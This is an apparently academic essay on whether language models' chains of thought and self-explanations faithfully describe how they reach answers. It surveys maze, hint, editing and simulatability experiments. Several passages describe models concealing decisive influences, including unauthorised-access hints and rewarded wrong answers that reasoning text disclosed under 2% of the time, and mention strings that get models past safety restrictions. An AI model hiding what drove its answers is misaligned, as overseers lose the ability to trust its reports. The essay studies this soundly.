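Sarkar writes about explanations that users ask for, while Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss the text that a model writes before its answer. They prefer to call this text "intermediate tokens", because "chain of thought" and "reasoning trace" suggest that it resembles human thinking. They dispute the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly realised something. A person who exclaims "aha" has undergone a change of internal state, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no such state, and that its next run differs from the one before only because the text is one token longer.

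This reply is premature, because a model's computation on each run depends on the whole sequence so far, and the latest tokens may have exposed an error or completed a pattern. Its activations could then change sharply just before it writes "aha", even though it carries no separate memory from one run to the next. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether this happens.

Their case rests more on experiments, above all one by an overlapping group, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A*, solved each training maze and recorded a trace of the squares it considered. One model learned from mazes paired with their own traces and correct paths. A second learned from mazes paired with their own correct paths but with traces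 from different mazes. A third learned from correct paths alone. After training, a program checked whether the traces that the models wrote followed the rules of A* for the given maze.

| Training data | Correct paths on mazes like those in training | Valid traces among those correct paths | Correct paths on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no traces | 0.1% |
| Paths with their own traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
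| Paths with swapped traces | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Writing a trace first greatly improved accuracy, but it hardly mattered whether the trace was related to the maze. Further training that rewarded only correct paths widened the gap, to 99.5% for the model with swapped traces and 89.6% for the other. In another version, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%, which suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than the meaning of the traces.

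The maze experiment is a counterexample to the common inference that, when a model answers better after writing out its reasoning, the content of that reasoning must be responsible. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the program compared each trace with the rules of A* and not with the computation inside the model. An accurate record of a bad search would fail this check, and a valid trace could pass it even if the model found the path in some other way.

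The maze experiments also don't show what commercial models do. A model that learned from swapped traces proves that a trace can be useful without being meaningful, but the big commercial models learned mostly from human writing, in which the reasoning usually bears on the conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing language model further on the mazes, though they acknowledge that its unknown earlier training makes those results hard to interpret. When the traces did belong to the mazes, nearly all the correct paths came with valid traces. In a related experiment, however, that share fell to about 52% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

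Kambhampati and colleagues draw a suitably limited conclusion. They do not hold that intermediate tokens can never have a meaning people can read, only that they need not have one, and that where they do, it may be a coincidence that arises because the training data contain similar passages by people. As a tentative alternative, they suggest that the tokens work like a helpful addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra string PA such that

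P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

where LLM(x) is the model's continuation of x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the string than without it. The inequality doesn't require the string to make sense to anyone, and researchers have already found unreadable strings that get models past their safety restrictions.

They think the misreading does practical harm. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, people who saw a model's reasoning or a summary of it were more likely to accept its wrong answers than people who saw only the answers. They propose checking the solutions directly instead of using the reasoning to judge whether to trust them.

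People who make this case can still accept that the models are capable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati accepts that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but he compares intermediate tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains in the same article that the model reasons as a person would. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the leading models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw intermediate text.

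### Tokens as state

Levy and colleagues agree that the text does not describe the model's reasoning. They regard it as state, which in computer science means the information a process needs to continue. This follows from the loop Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), in which only the tokens pass from one round to the next. Anything the model needs later must therefore be in the tokens or be recomputed from them.

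State only has to support what comes next, so it need not record what has happened, as a log does. The forgetful person at the whiteboard might write down a running total without the sums that led to it. She might also use private abbreviations, or symbols that look like gibberish to everyone else. An observer who read the board as an account of her thinking could therefore miss steps and misread what she wrote. Levy and colleagues illustrate both mistakes with the Catalan numbers.

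One mistake is to assume that the text is complete. The program that prints 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 already leaves out its sums. Levy and colleagues imagine a version that works out two numbers per round but writes down only the second, so that it prints 1, 5, 42 and recomputes the missing numbers when needed. It would still use 14 to calculate 42, but nobody could tell that from the sequence.

The other mistake is to assume that tokens have the same meaning in the model's computation as they do for the reader. Suppose a program adds 10 to every number before writing it down, and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts 10 from the last number and gives the correct answer, 42. A reader who read the sequence literally would think that every number in it was wrong. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach",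 the phrase might similarly encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

An incomplete explanation is less of a problem for faithfulness than one whose tokens had a private meaning would be. Every explanation leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to grade faithfulness by degree. An omission matters mainly when it misleads, as when a model doesn't mention a hint that decided its answer. But if the tokens had a private meaning, a reader could learn nothing about the model's process from their ordinary meaning.

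But the program that adds 10 shows only that a private code is possible. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that language models might not use one because they have learned from huge amounts of ordinary language, and a code would go against that training or take extra computation. If this is right, a model that writes "14" will tend to use it as 14. The small maze models started from scratch, without such training, so this reason does not apply to them.

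*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion from a similar starting point. It treats a chain of thought as hidden computation that the model writes out as visible tokens and can use again. On this account, the text may be wrong, misdescribe what caused the answer, or have no effect on later steps, but none of these is inevitable. Researchers can check by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

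### What "why did you say that?" asks for

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that "why did you say that?" usually asks for reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true. He calls this an explanation at the level of content, as opposed to the level of mechanism, and thinks that models can provide it. Few people who ask a model to explain itself want a list of activations. People don't report what their neurons did when they explain their own remarks either, because they have no access to it. So the complaint that models cannot explain themselves seems to hold them to a standard that human explanations don't meet. Sarkar concedes part of this, noting that people rarely mention low-level psychology or neurology when they explain human behaviour, and that their explanations still work well enough in everyday life.

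Choi's reply answers the demand for parameters and activations, but his own standard is too weak. He counts a justification as correct when it is consistent with the structure of its subject. A sound argument for answer C would pass, even if the model chose C only because of a hint in the prompt. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" normally wants the speaker's actual grounds, not other good grounds for saying the same thing. The speaker doesn't have to describe those grounds in terms of neurons or activations, but the grounds must have affected what she said.

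Cognitive scientists use a finer set of distinctions from the neuroscientist David Marr. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes them, the computational level is the problem a system is solving and why, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementational level is the physical parts that carry it out. The activations Sarkar demands are close to the implementational level. Choi's "content" covers both the problem and the procedure, and a model's explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other.

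### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found such a case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of "features", components that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features contributed to the answer.

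"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One makes a rough estimate, in which features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths produce 95.

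The researchers then asked the model, "Briefly, how did you get that?" It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. They attributed the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but training shaped the circuits that do the adding without any such example to copy.

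The explanation is correct at the computational level, since the model was adding 36 and 59. It is neither right nor wrong at the implementational level, because it doesn't mention any physical parts. Its error is at the algorithmic level, where it describes a sequence of steps that includes carrying a 1. The paths the researchers found contain no such step. The model instead gets the tens digit from its rough estimate, because a sum near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95, not 85 or 105. The explanation is still partly right at this level, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 using a memorised fact.

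*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) assesses faithfulness at the algorithmic level, so an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model is still unfaithful if its algorithm is different. By this standard, the school method is not a faithful explanation, even though it also gives 95.

Choi's point about everyday explanations doesn't justify the model's explanation either. The school method explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but the researchers had asked how the model got that answer. People can often say how they got an answer without knowing anything about neurons, for instance by saying that they added 60 and took away 1. Psychologists have found that such reports can be wrong too, but misreporting the procedure is a different failing from being unable to describe one's neurons.

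The researchers found nothing in the network that functions as the carried 1. A calculator that carries has something that does, and the network would need it too for its two paths to count as a way of implementing the school method. This holds even though *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

The researchers may have missed part of the model's computation, because their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger, since they also tested it by intervention. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, where it had to combine a volume number with the year the journal began.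 When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Whether these sceptics can call the text unfaithful

Sarkar makes two inconsistent claims. He writes that if a model has no access to the process behind its answer, its explanation cannot reflect that process "accurately or otherwise", which would rule out inaccurate descriptions as well as accurate ones. But he also cites evidence that models "can even systematically misrepresent the true reason" for their predictions, and a text can misrepresent a process only if it represents that process.

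Levy and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They remark that it would be odd to regard 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 as an explanation of how a program computed 42. If a chain of thought is like that, it is not an explanation and so cannot be unfaithful. But much of the evidence they cite comes from experiments in which the text left out something that influenced the answer, and that omission is a fault only if the text is supposed to describe the influences.

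They can avoid this problem because they distinguish reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. Suppose a fallen branch on a footpath looks like an arrow. Nobody put it there as a sign, but a walker who takes it for one gets a direction from it, and that direction is right or wrong. Similarly, a chain of thought may serve only as state in the model's computation and still describe a process when someone reads it as English. Researchers can then compare that description with what the model did. Sarkar could defend his talk of misrepresentation in the same way.

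This makes it coherent to call the text unfaithful, but it also means the text could be faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of each. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's chain of thought matched its internal steps, which included features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the text described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it inside the model.

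A sceptic can grant the match in the square-root case and still deny that the text was a report, because the match could be a coincidence. A report depends on the facts, so it would have been different if they had been different. The explanation of 36 + 59 seems to lack this dependence. If Lindsey and colleagues are right about where it came from, the model would probably have described carrying the 1 whatever its circuits were doing. Even if they had carried a 1, the description would have been accurate only by luck. Kambhampati and colleagues raise the same worry when they suggest that the link between the tokens and the model's internal computation may be "spurious rather than causal".

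On the usual definition, though, faithfulness requires only that an explanation match the process behind the answer, so an explanation that is right by luck is still faithful. The sceptics give a reason not to count on that match in the next case. This is a serious objection to relying on self-explanations, but it presupposes that they can be faithful. It would also be much weaker against a model whose explanations did depend on the process behind its answers.

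Levy and colleagues ask whether anyone could build such a model. Its tokens would have to carry the computation forward and describe it to people, and text that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. The next round of computation may need only a running total, while a reader would also want the sums behind it. They leave open whether ordinary language can do both at once.

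## The case that faithfulness needs only a process and a description of it

Suppose a backup program writes "1,200 files copied" to its log before it starts copying, and the disk fills up after 800. The log entry misdescribes what the program did, and anyone can find the error by counting the copied files, without asking whether the program believed the entry. On the process view, a language model's explanation can be wrong in the same way, because faithfulness is a relation between a description and a causal process, and it can hold or fail whether or not the model has beliefs.

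People who hold the process view reject premise 1 of the argument from belief, which says that explaining oneself faithfully means saying what one took to be true and acted on. They can stay neutral about whether models have beliefs, world models or expectations. Established usage also supports them. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their definition with heat maps in mind, and a heat map can mark the wrong words even though the software that drew it believes nothing.

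A critic might answer that the log entry gets its meaning from a programmer, who has beliefs and meant the words as a record, whereas nobody meant anything by the model's explanation. But a text can give its reader a right or wrong description even if nobody meant it as one, as with the fallen branch that looks like an arrow.

One drawback of the process view is that it doesn't treat explaining oneself as special. If faithfulness is only a match between a description and a process, a stranger who correctly guesses why the driver left the motorway explains her decision as faithfully as she does, and a researcher's account of a model can be as faithful as the model's own. Defenders can accept this, because they have other words, such as "honesty", for what is special about explaining oneself. Critics can keep a narrower sense of "faithful" for agents who state their own reasons, but using the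 wider sense is still not a category mistake.

### Comparing influences with mentions

Applying the process view requires a way to find out what an answer depended on. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

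Their definition generalises this comparison. A question contains several concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and each concept gets two numbers. One is its causal effect. A second language model rewrites the question so that the concept has a different value and everything else stays the same, and the researchers compare the answers before and after:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

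Here x is the question, C the concept, c′ any other value it could have, and Y the model's answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The other number is the effect the explanations imply, which is how often they present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. The faithfulness of the explanations for that question is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the explanations cite influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

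An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model decides on loan applications, and a researcher measures three concepts:

| Concept (invented) | Causal effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.40 | 0 |
| Years at current address | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Income | 0.30 | 0.9 |

The average effect is 0.25 and the average mention rate is 0.5. The effects differ from their average by 0.15, −0.20 and 0.05, and the mention rates from theirs by −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The correlation is therefore

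(0.15 × (−0.5) + (−0.20) × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4) / √(0.065 × 0.42) ≈ −0.45

The score is negative because the explanations never mention the postcode, the concept that matters most. If they mentioned it every time, the correlation would rise above 0.99. That would be too high, because they would still cite the applicant's years at the address 60% of the time, although this hardly affects the decision. The correlation depends on which concepts the explanations cite more often than others, not on whether each citation is warranted.

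Matton and colleagues tested three language models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 responses to each question. Because a correlation over a few concepts is unreliable, they used a statistical model that pools information across questions. The table gives its estimates, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
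|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models means little. Individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models gave the ambiguity of the question as their reason. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, which left it just as ambiguous, the GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. So the information about wealth had contributed to their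 refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training, which teaches models not to give potentially harmful answers, caused this.

The models also showed a bias on the same question. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth so that the man asking for help was the rich one, both GPT models became more likely to call him incompetent, and GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely. Their explanations did not reveal this influence either.

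One of the medical questions describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, arrives at hospital alert and oriented, and then refuses fluids and meals. Of all the concepts in the question, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10.

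These cases show two faults. An explanation can omit something that influenced the answer, as Claude's did with the patient's mental state, or cite something that had almost no influence. GPT-4o's explanations in the bake-sale case always cited the tasks the men were performing, which had an effect of 0.03.

The method reveals little when nothing in the question affects the answer much. In the bake-sale case, each of the three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was hardly any variation to correlate with, and the interval for the score ran from −0.18 to 1.00. The method also covers only what an answer depends on, not how the model uses it to reach the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its explanation described carrying a 1, which had the right inputs but the wrong procedure. Comparing influences with mentions would have missed the error.

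### Planted hints

A hint experiment is a simpler version of the same comparison, in which researchers plant a single influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. In one of their tests, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues, the correct option always stood in the same position in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned it.

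The 2025 Anthropic experiments that supplied the earlier example of unmentioned metadata tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, which gave the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it. Claude mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

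Anthropic also tried to raise these rates by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems. Its researchers expected that a model that relied more on its reasoning text would disclose more in it. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their reasoning text disclosed it less than 2% of the time.

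Later results are higher and vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the models switched to the hinted answer, the rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but the two studies used different prompts and versions of the model.

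Part of this spread comes from how researchers read the text. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also checked the cases that the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which separately judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, found that it did in 69.7%. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first according to the patterns and panel but seventh according to Claude.

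The disagreement was greatest for hints that appeal to someone's opinion, where the patterns and panel found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. In all of these cases the model had switched to the hinted answer, and the classifiers differed only about what its text conveyed. For example, a chain of thought can mention that a professor favours A and then argue for A on other grounds, without indicating that the professor's view influenced the answer. Young concludes that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model, but the results support the narrower claim that a single percentage means little unless the study states what counts as an acknowledgement.

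Material outside the user's message can also influence assistants that use tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Cues about the user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. Some cues summarised the preference, while others were raw emails or browsing histories from which the model had to infer it. Among answers that agreed with the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

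All 15 models did this less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern is consistent, but it is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a switched answer. Across the models, the answers that took a stance agreed with the cue only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of cue. Each question came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues but always picked a side would agree with them about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model was already committed without a cue. The cue may still have had no effect on some of the answers, and in those cases a text that doesn't mention tailoring is accurate.

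### Edits to the chain of thought

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues instead changed the chain of thought itself and checked whether the answer changed with it. Parcalabescu and Frank describe four kinds of edit: cutting the text short, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue, rewording the beginning, and replacing everything with dots. In their illustration, a model works out 3! as 1×2×3 = 6. The tester changes the 6 in the reasoning to an 8, and the model still answers 6. This counts as unfaithful because the answer did not change with the stated reasoning.

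But the tester introduced the mistaken 8. A model that can calculate that 3! is 6 has good reason to ignore it, and the model's original text, with the correct product, may have described its computation accurately. Parcalabescu and Frank add that in these experiments the chain of thought improved performance only marginally, so the models could often answer from the question alone. This affects how to interpret another finding by Lanham and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, that larger models give less faithful explanations. Larger models can answer more questions without the chain of thought, so they would depend on it less even if it were accurate.

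*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a newer version of the test to 16 leading models. It removes one sentence of reasoning at a time, in tasks where models judge the sentiment of a text or solve school mathematics problems. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. Some models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depended on their steps much more. The paper uses the term "decorative" for reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on.

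Decorative text can still be accurate, however. A teacher who knows a proof by heart can reach the same conclusion if someone erases the third line from the board, and what she writes may still be how she thinks about the problem. Text that a model uses can also be inaccurate, since the maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues found more correct paths when they wrote traces unrelated to the maze. Editing experiments therefore show whether a model uses its text, which on the process view is a separate question from whether the text describes what the model does.

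### Self-consistency and the unknown process

Parcalabescu and Frank accept the standard definition of faithfulness but argue that the existing tests all measure self-consistency instead. The tests give a model specially designed inputs and check whether its outputs fit together, without comparing the explanation with anything inside the model. A model might use one set of parameters to produce its answers and another to produce its explanations. If the answers and explanations still fit together, the model would pass every test even though its explanations had no connection with how it reached its answers. Parcalabescu and Frank also compared the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely.

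Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two without editing the input. They consider this a small step towards a model's internals, but they class it as a measure of self-consistency too.

The objection is right that experiments on inputs and outputs cannot confirm that an explanation describes the model's steps correctly. But they can refute what the explanation implies about the influences on an answer. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders and the model's preference changed with them, they learned that the process was sensitive to gender. An explanation that denies this is false about the process, and nobody needs to look inside the model to know it. The objection does not help the argument from belief either. Parcalabescu and Frank regard a true measure of faithfulness as an unsolved problem,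 which presupposes that there is something to measure.

A broader objection is that nobody fully knows how a large model reaches an answer, so there is nothing to compare its explanation with. Matton and colleagues grant that faithfulness generally has no "ground truth". But a description makes many separate claims, and people can check some of them without knowing the rest. The user of the backup program can count the files without reading its source code. For a few simple tasks, such as adding 36 and 59, researchers have also traced part of the computation and compared the model's explanation with it. Without a full account of the computation, they still can't give an overall score for faithfulness. A figure such as 25% is the share of explanations that passed one particular check, and those that failed might have been accurate in every other respect.

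### Models that vary from run to run

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that the usual tests rely on the three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg described, and that none of the three holds for language models. The models' answers vary from run to run and with changes in punctuation, which undermines the two assumptions that link predictions to reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues also reject the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, because a model may disregard the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment.

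Repeated sampling deals with the variation between runs. Matton and colleagues compare distributions of answers over 50 responses, so a single stray answer has little effect on their result. Sensitivity to wording requires a control. If deleting a comma shifts a model's answers as much as swapping the candidates' genders, the apparent effect of gender may just be instability. If swapping the genders shifts the answers and deleting the comma doesn't, the objection is answered for that case.

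Independence is a harder problem. Suppose a patient has a rash and a fever, and either alone would lead a model to the same diagnosis. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero. An explanation that cites both would seem to have invented its reasons, even though it was correct. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest that future work change several at once. In this example, removing both symptoms would reveal that the diagnosis depends on them.

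Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves suggest that the sentiment case could count as evidence of unfaithfulness, because an explanation that credits certain words must be wrong if the prediction stays the same without them. The example of the patient with two symptoms shows that this doesn't follow. Their objection gives good reason to distrust a single run or a single deletion, but it doesn't undermine a large effect that persists over many samples and holds up against a control.

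### Omission and misdescription

Barez and colleagues hold that a faithful chain of thought must meet three conditions: its reasoning must be sound, its steps must causally affect the answer, and it must disclose all the relevant causes. If faithfulness is a match between a text and a process, soundness should not be a condition, because a text can faithfully report a mistaken computation. The hint experiments test the last condition, completeness. Barez and colleagues don't interpret completeness strictly, and they accept that a text can be useful without matching the internal computation one to one.

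Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A language model computes many things in parallel, and a text that presents one step at a time has to leave most of them out. Barez and colleagues describe the computation similarly and conclude that the text will usually omit influential factors. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether to call such a text unfaithful than about how models work.

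Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint experiment with three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint. For the texts that didn't mention it, they tested whether the answer changed when they replaced the text with three dots, and whether it changed when they made the model unlearn a single reasoning step. By the unlearning test, at least half of the supposedly unfaithful texts that they could evaluate for Llama-3.2-3B counted as faithful. But both tests resemble Lanham's edits. They show that the text, or the knowledge behind one of its steps, affected the answer, but a text can affect an answer without describing why the model chose it.

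Their next argument is that a model that leaves out a hint for lack of room should mention it sooner or later if it explains itself often enough. They generated 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for Google's gemma-3-4b came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the figures for the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more samples made little difference.

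This measure is weak evidence because any event that happens occasionally becomes likely over enough attempts. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its explanations would have about a 0.89 chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, but a type that the model mentions once in a thousand explanations would stay below 2%, with no visible growth. They also report that the program that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged. Their findings from the other two tests held when they repeated those tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, but this does not correct the counts used to compute faithful@k.

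The experiment also did not give the models more space, since it collected more explanations rather than longer ones. Anthropic's results count against lack of space as a general excuse for omissions, because the chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 when it sees neither the hint nor any text influenced by it. If the researchers add the hint to the question but keep the original chain of thought, the probability rises to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. If they instead remove the hint and insert the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing it, the probability is 0.40, so the indirect effect, which runs through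 the text, is 0.30.

Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for the professor hint in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts did not mention the hint. They also found it in several settings with two larger models. So these texts helped to produce the answer, rather than merely rationalising one that the model had already reached.

Even so, the texts can still be misleading. An analyst might learn which supplier her manager prefers, write a memo arguing for that supplier, and be persuaded by it. The memo would have contributed to her decision, and every argument in it may have influenced her. But it would mislead anyone who took it as a full account of her decision, because she would have written a different memo without the manager's preference.

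Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission alone does not make an explanation unfaithful, but it matters what is omitted. A backup log can leave out the disk's temperature without misleading anyone, but not the fact that an operator stopped the job halfway. In the hint experiments, the explanation omits the hint, which is the one thing that changed the answer from D to C. Their defence also covers only omissions, so it does not apply to GPT-4o's explanations in the bake-sale case, which always cited the men's tasks although these had almost no effect on the answer.

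## The case that a faithful explanation is one that helps predict the model

A company uses a language model to screen job applicants. The model rejects a woman, explaining that she lacks experience and that it does not consider gender. Anyone who trusts this explanation will expect the model to reject a man with the same record. If it accepts him, the explanation has led to a wrong prediction, and on one view that makes the explanation unfaithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who use a similar hiring example, hold that people who read a faithful explanation should get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this property simulatability.

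Like the process view, the predictive view rejects premise 1 of the argument from belief, but it requires even less, since the explanation need not match anything inside the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and they explicitly exclude accounts of internal computation. In one of their cases, Google's Gemma-3-27B read a script containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. "The parameter names misled the model" is a good explanation in their sense because people can use it to predict what renaming the parameters will do.

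An explanation can also be useful in this way when the policy it describes is foolish. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If the model followed this rule, an auditor could learn from the explanation exactly where the model is too strict and where it is too lax.

Simulatability also differs from plausibility. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting the most important piece of evidence as fluent prose improved prediction only very slightly, while plain templates that presented whole sentences of evidence helped much more.

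### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the paper by Mayne and his co-authors, turns the predictive view into a measure. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under study answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a related question, such as one about a patient who differs only in age.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the related question. It guesses once from the original question and answer alone, and once with the explanation as well.
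4. The first model answers the related question, which settles whether each guess was right.

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) compares the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanations:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor faces 1,000 related questions and gets 70% right without explanations and 79% with them. Its errors fall from 300 to 210, a reduction of 30%, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Dividing by the original error rate distinguishes this gain from a rise from 90% to 99%, which is also nine points but removes 90% of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means that they made the predictor less accurate.

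The related questions must be close to the original. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. An observer couldn't predict from this whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't give the bill's weight. A wrong guess would therefore reveal little about the explanation. To keep the questions close, the researchers drew them from seven existing datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and paired questions that differed in at most two features.

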